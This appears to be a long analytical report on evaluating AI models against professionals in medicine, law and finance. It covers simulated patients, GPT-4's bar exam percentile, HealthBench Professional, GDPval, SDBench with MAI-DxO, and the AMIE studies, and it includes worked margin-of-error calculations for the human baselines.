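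One of their examples begins with a message about vomiting that suggests food poisoning. Over the next three messages, the patient reports thirst and tiredness, then diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, and finally stomach pain and strange breathing. These are signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of too little insulin. Advice to rest, drink and eat bland food would suit the first message but could delay emergency care.

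Doctors wrote four cases like this, and in July 2026 the team ran them on models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Adding a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first and correct unsafe plans reduced this to 0 of 12. Advice in a first reply is not always wrong, and most of these replies also included questions. Without the instruction, the models still corrected 8 of the 9 unsafe plans that patients announced, such as going to sleep with symptoms of ketoacidosis.

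These patients followed fixed scripts, so they revealed the important facts whatever the model asked. Hua and colleagues therefore also ran two of the cases with a simulated patient who answered only what the model asked. In the vomiting case, the patient revealed the diabetes before the scripted warning signs in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. The instruction changed the order in which the models did things but did not make them ask about the decisive fact, a failure that a fixed script alone would have hidden.

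The evidence is thin. The study ran each model only once per condition on each of four cases. None of the cases was harmless, so the study could not measure how often a cautious model alarms people unnecessarily. The argument is stronger, because MediQ and Hx2Dx Arena both open with a clear complaint and so cannot test whether a model would recover from a misleading first message.

The format of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In a 2026 study, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the study made the model choose one of four letters and kept it from asking questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot.

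### What simulation can support

The main advantage of simulation is control. Mansouri and colleagues can give a simulated patient a good memory and then a bad one without changing anything else. A real patient can't have the same illness once as a clear speaker and once as a confused one. A simulated patient can also have a dangerous condition without risk to anyone, whereas Bean and colleagues, who worked with human participants, used invented scenarios partly to avoid putting them in danger.

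Simulated conversations are also easy to repeat. Researchers can run a new model on last year's cases with the same patient program, and run each case ten times to see how much the result varies. Testing a new model with people requires new participants, because anyone who has seen a scenario already knows the answer.

When the people are members of the public, scale is a bigger obstacle than cost. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total for 2,400 answers, not counting the researchers' time and platform fees. But collecting those answers took eight weeks, and testing KlinikeBench's 31 models on its 333 cases takes more than 10,000 interviews.

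Simulation is most convincing when a study compares two conditions that differ in one respect, as VeriSim does. It can also reveal failures, because a model that does not find the decisive fact when the patient is cooperative and truthful will probably do no better with someone who forgets and rambles. Before concluding this, researchers have to rule out faults in the simulator, such as the word matching that misled the model in Ling's experiment.

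A high score with a simulated patient is weaker evidence, because the simulator may have made the task easy. It may also make the task harder, if the simulated patient volunteers less than a real one would. A model's 54% accuracy in Hx2Dx Arena could therefore be above or below what it would achieve with real patients.

Evidence about clients is thinner than evidence about patients, because neither DLawBench nor LexPilot put a real client into the conversation.

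Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in every field the test covers, and reporting whether the models stay in the same order. Tests with people are needed even when the order holds, since in ChatBench one model's 25-point lead over another shrank to 9 points or fewer once people were using them.

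## Experts as the standard of comparison

A score such as 54% correct diagnoses does not show whether a model is better or worse than a doctor, even if the patients are real. That comparison requires an expert reference point, and test makers use the pass mark or score distribution of a professional exam, the marks experts earn on the same tasks, or the verdicts of judges who compare expert and model work without knowing which is which. Many tests have none of these, only an answer key written by experts.

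### Pass marks and percentiles

A pass mark is the lowest score a licensing body accepts, so a model that beats it has shown the minimum knowledge the exam demands. For a human candidate, a pass also suggests other abilities, because the candidate has usually spent years in law school or on hospital wards. A model has no such training, so its pass is evidence only about what the exam tests.

A percentile seems more informative because it places the model among people, but it depends on who is in the comparison group. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored in around the top 10% on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 points on multiple choice and 140 on writing. The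 most common pass mark is 270, and Arizona's high threshold is 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of the top-10% figure. The exam's makers publish no percentiles for the total score, and OpenAI did not explain its calculation. A chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois does put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. Martínez compared the same scores with other groups:

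| Comparison group | Score of 280 | Score of 300 | Score of 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 73rd percentile | 90th | 98th |
| July candidates | 48th | 70th | 90th |
| First-time candidates | 41st | 64th | 82nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 15th | 48th | 74th |

The first two rows come from Illinois charts and the others are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, which is twice their average on the multiple-choice half. He calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark x and pass rate, using σ = (x − μ) / z, where μ is the mean and z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share who failed. In this distribution, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and 64% score below 300. This means 33% of first-time candidates pass with a score below 300, which is 48%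 of the 69% who pass.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. For comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, Martínez prefers the candidates who passed the exam. Even they are a poor stand-in for practicing lawyers, because they took it just after months of study and before doing much legal work. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original simulation reject GPT-4's lower ranking.

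GPT-4's essay score is also open to question. The original graders were lawyers, but they compared its essays with sample good answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guides. They had not been trained as bar examiners, and the first round of grading was not blind. If the essay score of 140 is right, it puts GPT-4 at only the 15th percentile among candidates who passed, compared with the 69th for multiple choice.

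The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam is much better supported than its reported percentile. GPT-4 scored 158 points on the multiple-choice section, so it would have failed at the usual pass mark only if its essays had scored below 112, which is about the 4th percentile for first-time candidates.

Small changes in accuracy can also produce large changes in rank. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions with a one-line instruction, then with a detailed prompt that included sample questions and answers. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 79.5%, which moved the model from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among candidates who passed.

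The CFA Institute, which runs the main international qualification for financial analysts, does not publish the percentage of questions a candidate must get right. Researchers who say that a model passed its exams have therefore had to estimate the pass mark. The estimate matters less as scores rise. The leading models now get well over 90% on new Japanese accounting and tax exams, so comparing them with a pass mark no longer reveals much about how good they are.

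### Doctors marked on the same rubric

Experts can answer the same questions as the model and be marked in the same way. OpenAI did this for HealthBench (2025), in which a model writes the next reply in a health conversation. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 doctors wrote rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation.

Doctors who wrote replies without help scored lower than models from September 2024, although they could improve those models' replies by editing them. By April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1 were outscoring the doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* also reports OpenAI's main caveat that doctors don't normally answer medical questions by writing chat messages. The comparison therefore supports a claim about written replies to health questions, not about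 what a doctor would do with the patient in the room.

HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, allows a fairer comparison. Its 525 tasks are questions that clinicians ask a chatbot in their own work, such as how to manage a patient, how to word a note, or what the research shows. OpenAI asked doctors to answer tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. The doctors could not use AI tools.

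Doctors wrote the rubrics, in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-5.4 grades the answers. To stop models from gaining points by giving exhaustive answers, the benchmark deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the benchmark for clinicians, gives the scores below. ChatGPT for Clinicians is GPT-5.4 in a product with medical search and templates for routine documents.

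| Type of task | Share of tasks | Doctors | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 48.8% | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 27.0% | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 14.9% | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| All tasks | 100% | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

More than half of ChatGPT for Clinicians' 15-point lead over the doctors comes from writing and documentation, where it led by 32 points on about a quarter of the tasks. Its lead is about 8 points on advice about a patient's care, which is closest to what people usually mean by a doctor's expertise. GPT-5.4 alone beat the doctors by only 4.4 points overall. Other models scored close to the doctors or below them, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8 and Grok 4.20 at 36.1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on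 clinical tasks*.

The doctors wrote their answers without seeing the rubric, and they lost marks for leaving out anything another doctor had listed, including points a colleague might take for granted. Their score of 43.7 therefore does not mean that they were wrong more than half the time.

The choice of tasks also lowers everyone's scores. OpenAI over-represented difficult conversations by a factor of about 3.5, and about a third of the tasks come from doctors deliberately trying to make the models fail. Reviewers judged difficulty by how OpenAI's own models had done, so the selection probably lowered those models' scores more than the doctors'. Consistent with this, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 on typical tasks and the doctors 55.7, but the two were statistically tied on difficult ones. A benchmark with the usual mix of easy and hard questions would probably have shown a larger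 lead for the product.

OpenMFM goes too far in describing the doctors' answers as "a true human upper bound". Each answer came from one doctor, and a second doctor could have caught omissions. The doctors also had unlimited time, but this would have helped only those who used it.

OpenAI built HealthBench Professional, makes the product that came first on it and uses its own model as the grader, so independent results matter. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that tests medical AI, reran the benchmark on 22 models. The ten models that ranked highest on the project's overall index all scored better on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions. This fits OpenAI's scores, in which its product's largest advantage over doctors was in writing. The project left out the original HealthBench because it no longer distinguished between models well enough.

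Newer models score higher. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, compared with 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three are well above the doctors' 43.7%. The comparison is reasonable because GPT-5.4 was the grader both times. Changing the grader can move scores by several points. In *MeditronFO* (2026), an OpenAI model scored 6.4 points lower on one part of HealthBench when Gemma 4 did the grading than when OpenAI's grader did.

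### When experts write only the answer key

Most of the legal and financial tests, including PRBench, DLawBench and BigFinanceBench, have an answer key or rubric written by experts but no score for experts. Their results show how often each model matched the key, but not whether a model scoring 59% is below expert level, because nobody knows what an expert would score.

HealthBench Professional shows how misleading it can be to assume that experts would score 100%. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, while doctors in the right specialty scored 43.7. Without the doctors' answers for comparison, the model's score would suggest that it had less than half of a doctor's ability.

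An answer key is usually better than the work of any one expert because several people have written, checked and corrected it. An expert working alone is also more likely to make a mistake on longer tasks. If a financial question takes ten steps and an analyst gets each step right 97% of the time, they will get all ten right only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

But experts don't always score low. On Fin-RATE's questions about company filings, they scored about twice as high as GPT-5 did when given the right passages, while on FinSearchComp's complex global investigations they barely beat the best model. When a test reports no human score, experts might therefore score far above the model or below it, and the difficulty of the questions doesn't reliably indicate which.

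### Blind comparisons of finished work

Much professional work has no answer key. Two good legal memos, for example, can differ in structure, emphasis and length. Judges can instead compare an expert's version with a model's and say which they prefer.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

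The team released 220 of the tasks and used them for the main comparison. Other professionals in the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model did each task three times, and three judges graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

In the original GDPval evaluation, Claude Opus 4.1 did best: judges rated its work better than or as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. According to Towards AI's *GPT-5.2 Arrives with a Breakthrough on GDPVal and long context*, the rate was 12.4% for GPT-4o, 38.8% for GPT-5, 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro.

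These figures count ties as successes, so a model that equals an expert would score above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, each would win or tie 55% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored well above 55%.

The newsletter concluded that AI had advanced from "skilled intern" to "senior manager" for many tasks. GDPval can't support the comparison to a senior manager, whose job is largely to decide what needs doing. In GDPval, the people who wrote the prompts had already decided that and supplied the full context. Patwardhan and colleagues note that in real work it often takes effort to find out what the task is, and they found that models did worse when they received less context.

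A win rate also ignores how bad the losses are. Suppose judges prefer a model's contract to a lawyer's 70% of the time, but one in fifty of the model's contracts leaves out the clause that protects the client. A law firm might reasonably stay with the lawyer. Some of the models' failures in GDPval were serious. Gemini and Grok often did not deliver a promised file, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

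The comparison in GDPval was also not completely blind. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Judges who recognized a model's work might have marked it down or favored its polish. The judges who preferred SimCourt's simulated trials to transcripts of real ones may have been influenced in the same way. The expert whose work served as the standard in GDPval had an advantage, because they had also written the request and knew exactly what it meant.

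The overall win rate covers all 44 occupations, so a model with an overall rate of 70% could have a rate well above or below 70% for lawyers, nurses or financial analysts.

Later rankings have dropped the human comparison. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs models on the GDPval tasks with web browsing and other tools, and rates them by comparing their work with one another's. The ratings therefore do not show how often judges would prefer a model's work to a professional's. They use the Elo system from chess, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash set at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late 2026 with 1866. On the usual Elo scale, that 266-point lead over DeepSeek means judges would prefer Claude's work about 82% of the time.

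### When experts disagree

A comparison with experts also depends on how often experts agree with each other. In GDPval, two professionals judging the same pair of products agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, so by this measure it was nearly as good as another human judge.

Agreement between experts is the level that one more expert would reach, and a model grader can exceed it, although people often treat it as the highest possible score. Suppose each doctor judges a criterion correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two doctors then agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a perfect grader would agree with any one doctor 80% of the time.

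*MeditronFO* tested Gemma 4 on 29,511 HealthBench judgments of whether a reply met a criterion, each labeled by two to five doctors. It measured agreement with macro F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and weights "met" and "not met" equally. Doctors scored 0.672 against one another, and Gemma scored 0.698 against the doctors.

Gemma was therefore slightly closer to a typical doctor's judgment than another doctor was. This does not prove that it was right more often, because doctors with the same training may share the same mistakes, and a grader that copied those mistakes would score well. The result also shows how much doctors disagree about what a good reply contains, which limits how precisely any rubric can separate a doctor from a model.

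### What moves a human score

In the paper *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) recommend how to design, run and report human baselines, which are studies that measure people's performance for comparison with AI. They based the recommendations on research about measurement and AI evaluation, then turned them into a checklist and used it to review 115 baselines. They conclude that existing baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons, including claims that a model is "super-human".

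*HumanVQA* (2026) found similar gaps in reporting when it checked the papers behind 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. These benchmarks don't test professional skill, but leaving out the time limit would matter just as much in ones that do.

The human baseline depends most clearly on who takes the test. Artificial Analysis reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, people with doctorates in the subject score 65%, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access. A model scoring 50% would beat the non-experts but not the experts. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0%, so the choice of baseline no longer matters for the leading models on this test.

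Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recommends testing a much broader sample, representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. This suits the paper's aim of measuring general cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning. On a medical licensing exam, however, even a weak model would outperform nearly all of these adults, since few have studied medicine.

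Combining experts also raises the standard. If three doctors each diagnose 70% of cases correctly and make independent mistakes, a majority vote will be right about 78% of the time. A model that scores 75% would be more accurate than the average doctor but less accurate than the panel.

The comparison also depends on the time and tools available. Bar candidates work under a time limit and without books. Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect took the exam with the books open, because it was trained on a vast body of text. The doctors in HealthBench Professional had no time limit and could search the web. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same instructions, answer format and tools. That makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in scores, but it may put people in conditions they never work in. Someone deciding whether to replace a lawyer's work with a model's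 needs to know how well the lawyer does with a normal library, deadline and colleagues.

Pay and motivation are harder to see in a published score. A bar candidate has a career at stake, while a study participant may lose nothing by guessing. If 15% of participants guess on four-option questions and score 25%, while the rest try and score 80%, the average is about 72%. A model that scored 75% would be above the human average but below the people who tried. Bonuses for correct answers, like those in ChatBench, can reduce this problem.

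*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help people misuse chemistry or biology, but its guidance on human baselines applies to any field. Under this standard, test makers should report who the participants were, how they were recruited, what they scored, how their performance was elicited, and how their conditions differed from the model's. Test makers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

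### Experts who work with a model

All these comparisons test experts and models separately, but fewer doctors now work without AI. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, 72% of American doctors said they used AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier, The Decoder reports. The doctors in HealthBench Professional had to work without it. Their score helps to show what a model can do alone, but it may understate how well those doctors would do in their usual practice.

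Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that researchers should also measure how well people and AI systems work as a team. They propose keeping tests of models alone as a cheap first check, using simulated people to try out ways of working together, and testing with real participants before releasing a system for important work. They cite research in which a more accurate model made the team less effective because people found it harder to predict when the model would be wrong.

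The early HealthBench results illustrate why doctors working with a model need a separate score. Doctors writing alone scored lowest in the comparison with the September 2024 models, but doctors who edited the models' replies improved them. Testing doctors only on their own replies would have suggested that they had little to add.

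## Doctors and AI systems on the same interactive cases

Hardly any of the interactive tests described so far include scores for professionals. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft AI ran one that does, a 2025 study in which 21 doctors and a range of language models diagnosed difficult cases by sending requests to the same program. The abstract describes the accuracy of Microsoft's own AI system as "four times higher" than the doctors'.

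### How SDBench works

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) uses 304 consecutive puzzling cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series, published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a tumor that caused low blood sugar in a newborn. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. One, for example, describes a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital who has a fever, dangerously low oxygen, cloudy patches on his lung scans and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood. The doctor or model can then ask questions and order tests before making one final diagnosis.

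A language model called the gatekeeper (o4-mini) has the whole case, including the diagnosis. It reveals a finding only when the doctor or model being tested makes a request that would produce it in a hospital. It does not interpret results, and it withholds a telltale finding until they order the exact test that shows it. The gatekeeper replies in clinical language, like that of a medical record, so SDBench does not test how well a doctor or model talks to patients.

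In early trials, many requests were for details missing from the published case. Because the reply "not available" gave clues, the gatekeeper generates a made-up result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as made up. Hx2Dx Arena instead lists such tests as unavailable.

The gatekeeper knows the diagnosis, so the results it invents could be biased toward that diagnosis. A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of its replies, which included both real and invented results. They flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and, after discussion, agreed that none had given away the diagnosis. A reviewer who reads replies one at a time could still miss a slight bias that builds up over a whole case.

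Every case also produces a bill for visits and tests. To price a test, a language model translates the order into the billing codes that American hospitals use.

Another model, o3, grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as correct. A 4 means the core disease is right and the patient's treatment would be largely the same. An answer with the right type of disease but the wrong cause or site gets a 3. This marking is stricter than in Hx2Dx Arena, where partly correct answers count as successes. Doctors who checked a sample of the grades rarely disagreed with them.

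### What the doctors and models scored

Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five doctors who confer before each move. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the last checks that the orders are valid.

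In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 fixed on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in the hospital in the first round and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test supported this. The total cost was $795.

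These are the main results, with o3 as the model inside MAI-DxO:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 | 304 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | 304 |

The most accurate doctor scored 41%, below GPT-4o. Dividing cost by accuracy gives about $14,900 per correct diagnosis for the doctors and about $3,000 for MAI-DxO with a budget.

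The five roles raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 points without a budget, a difference that was not statistically significant, while cutting its test costs by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models was 11 points. Combining several panels raised o3's accuracy significantly, but a patient would have to undergo every test that any of the panels ordered.

### The "four times higher" claim

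The 79.9% for MAI-DxO covers all 304 cases, while the doctors worked on only the newest 56, from 2024 and 2025, which the developers had set aside until they finished the system.

Comparing the doctors and the AI systems on the same cases does not narrow the gap. Nori and colleagues plotted the models' results on only the 56 cases the doctors were given, and the AI systems tended to do better on these than on the full set. If that is because these newer cases are easier, the doctors solved only one in five even though they had the easier cases. The models probably did not succeed by memorizing the cases, because most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended.

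The choice of doctors matters more, because SDBench gives no credit for a good referral. Seventeen of the doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. A generalist who suspects a rare cancer sends the patient to a specialist, which is often the right decision.

The working conditions probably lowered the doctors' scores too. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, other online sources and language models, partly because a search could have turned up the published case. At work, doctors can look things up and consult colleagues. The study set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which encouraged them to work quickly. They averaged 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. Doctors who spent more on tests tended to get more cases right, so slower, more thorough investigation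 might have raised their scores.

Nori and colleagues call the doctors' results a first approximation. They report who the doctors were and how they worked, which is the kind of detail Wei and colleagues recommend in their checklist for human baselines. Nori and colleagues also ask whether such a system should be compared with a single doctor or with a hospital team of generalists and specialists. A team would surely do much better than the doctors' 19.9%. The hospitals that made the published diagnoses had specialists, laboratories and as much time as the patient's illness allowed.

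The right comparison depends on the decision the score is meant to inform. A clinic with one generalist and no specialist nearby could reasonably compare MAI-DxO with that generalist. A large hospital should compare it with its own team, but SDBench has no score for a hospital team.

### A new comparison in 2026

In October 2026, *Science* published a new version of the study, in which the doctors, again generalists, could consult references. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives MAI-DxO's accuracy on the journal cases as 83% and the doctors' as 36%. MAI-DxO's score is about 2.3 times the doctors', and the gap has shrunk from 60 points to 47.

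Access to references probably explains some of the rise from 19.9% to 36%, though other changes in the study could have contributed. The doctors could use the internet as well as textbooks, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Any who found the published case would have raised the average without working out the diagnosis themselves. However, the 36% was scored by generalists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists.

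The new version also includes cases from a database of emergency room admissions, which are closer to what doctors see every day. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 80% of them right and was 1.7 times as accurate as the doctors. If both figures describe the same run, the doctors scored about 47%. This result partly answers one criticism of the original benchmark, which contained only hard cases and no healthy patients. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they therefore couldn't tell how the system would do with common conditions, or how often it would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

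GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best among the models the team tried inside MAI-DxO. 凤凰网 reports that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and that the five roles added to it. Its article *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a case that shows what the roles can add. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone ordered several tests for a nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's earlier stomach bypass surgery and low-fruit diet, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy.

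### How uncertain the doctors' score is

The 21 doctors made 764 diagnoses in the 2025 study. If each diagnosis were an independent trial, the 95% margin of error for their score would be:

1.96 × √(0.199 × 0.801 / 764) = 0.028, or about ±3 points

But the diagnoses are not independent, because they cover only 56 cases, with about 14 doctors on each. Most of the 14 will miss a very hard case, so the fourteenth answer adds much less information about doctors in general than the first.

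The usual correction divides the number of observations by a "design effect". If m doctors diagnose each case and ρ is the correlation between two doctors' results on the same case, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one doctor's success reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. Assuming a correlation of 0.3:

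- Design effect: 1 + 13 × 0.3 = 4.9
- Effective number of diagnoses: 764 / 4.9 = 156
- Margin of error: 1.96 × √(0.199 × 0.801 / 156) = 0.063, or about ±6 points

The 0.3 is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Even if all 14 doctors always succeeded or failed together, the 764 diagnoses would be equivalent to 56 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about ±10 points.

Doctors also differ in skill, and each diagnosed about 36 cases, so one unusually good doctor affects many results. If the correlation between results from the same doctor were 0.05, it would add 35 × 0.05 = 1.75 to the design effect and widen the margin of error to about ±7 points.

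The model's score is uncertain too. A system that gets 80% of 56 cases right has a margin of about ±10.5 points. If the two scores are independent, the margin for the difference between the model and the doctors is about √(6.3² + 10.5²), or 12 points. If the measured gap were 60 points, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 72, and the model would be far ahead. If the measured gap were 5 points, the true gap could be anywhere from 7 points in the doctors' favor to 17 in the model's, so the test would not show which was better. Comparing the two case by case would narrow these ranges somewhat, because the hard cases are partly the same for both.

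The margins cover only chance variation in which cases and doctors the study included. They don't account for how specialists, or the same doctors with a library, would have scored. The 2026 version of the study shows how much such differences can matter, as the doctors' score there was 16 points higher, well outside the ±6.

### AMIE and actors who play patients

SDBench leaves out the conversation with a patient. Medical schools test this conversation in an objective structured clinical examination, where examiners mark students on interviews with actors playing patients. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues adapted this format in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (*Nature*, 2025) to compare doctors with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system.

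AMIE is based on PaLM 2, a language model that is now very old, and was trained partly on transcripts of real medical visits. In simulated consultations, copies of the model also played the doctor, the patient and a critic that was given the diagnosis. The doctor copy then repeated the consultation using the critic's comments, and the improved conversations were added to the training data.

The study used 159 scenarios (75 from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from the United Kingdom). For each scenario, an actor had two text chats of up to 20 minutes in random order, one with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care doctors, and did not know which was which. AMIE and the doctor then each listed three to ten possible diagnoses and proposed a plan. Three specialists in the relevant field rated both, also without knowing which was which.

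The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. These measures included empathy and communication as well as medical quality. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate. It always listed ten, while the doctors averaged 5.36, but it was still significantly ahead when only the first diagnosis on each list counted.

Tu and colleagues also had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. It was about as accurate as with its own conversations, and significantly more accurate than the doctors in both cases. This suggests that the doctors asked equally useful questions but AMIE made better use of the answers. In Hx2Dx Arena, by contrast, the weaker models were much more accurate when they diagnosed from another model's interview. The patient actors may explain part of the difference. They were medical students, junior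 doctors and nurse practitioners with experience of these exams, and probably described their symptoms more clearly than most patients would. The first ten turns of both AMIE's and the doctors' conversations contained enough information for an accurate list of diagnoses.

### Does text chat handicap doctors?

The main objection to the study is that doctors do not normally interview patients by typing. They are used to hearing a patient's voice and, on video, seeing the patient's face. The doctors in the study had two practice sessions, while AMIE had trained extensively for this kind of conversation. AMIE also wrote longer and more structured replies, which can suggest more time and care.

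Tu and colleagues accept the objection and warn against treating the study as typical medical practice. The objection is weaker for diagnosis than for communication. AMIE diagnosed as well from the doctors' conversations as from its own, so typing does not seem to have kept the doctors from getting the facts, though it could easily have made them seem less warm.

A 2026 study with speech and video supports that view. For *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice (2026)*, researchers ran 120 simulated remote consultations, 30 in each of four groups. Primary care doctors did as well as or better than an AI system called AI co-clinician in every area:

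| | Primary care doctors | AI co-clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 84.2% | 73.3% |
| Management plan | 90.0% | 81.7% |

With 30 consultations per group, the margins of error on these scores overlap. The doctors' largest leads were in empathy, checking what the patient had understood, and taking a thorough medical history. AMIE had beaten doctors on empathy in text, so whether doctors or AI score higher on empathy may depend on the medium. However, AI co-clinician is a different system, and a speaking version of AMIE might have done better. Google announced one in August 2026, again demonstrated in simulated settings (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*).

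*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (*Nature*, 2026) extended the comparison beyond the first visit. Each actor had one series of three text chats with AMIE and another with a doctor. The chats in each series were about two days apart, so AMIE and the doctor both had to adjust their plans as new information came in.

### AMIE with 100 real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE that ran on Gemini 2.5. Between April and November 2025, 100 real patients of a primary care practice in Boston chatted with it by text, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about the complaint and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk or became very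 distressed.

The supervising doctors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. In three cases they added something or corrected an error. In one of these, AMIE had given a future date for a surgery that had already happened. The absence of stops is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic's staff had also sent emergencies elsewhere beforehand, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies.

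Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched this diagnosis for 56% of the 98 patients who kept their appointment, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions for 75% of these patients and among its first seven for 90%.

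Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the doctors who had seen the patients. The researchers put both into the same format, and the raters guessed correctly which was which only 59% of the time, little better than chance. The ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

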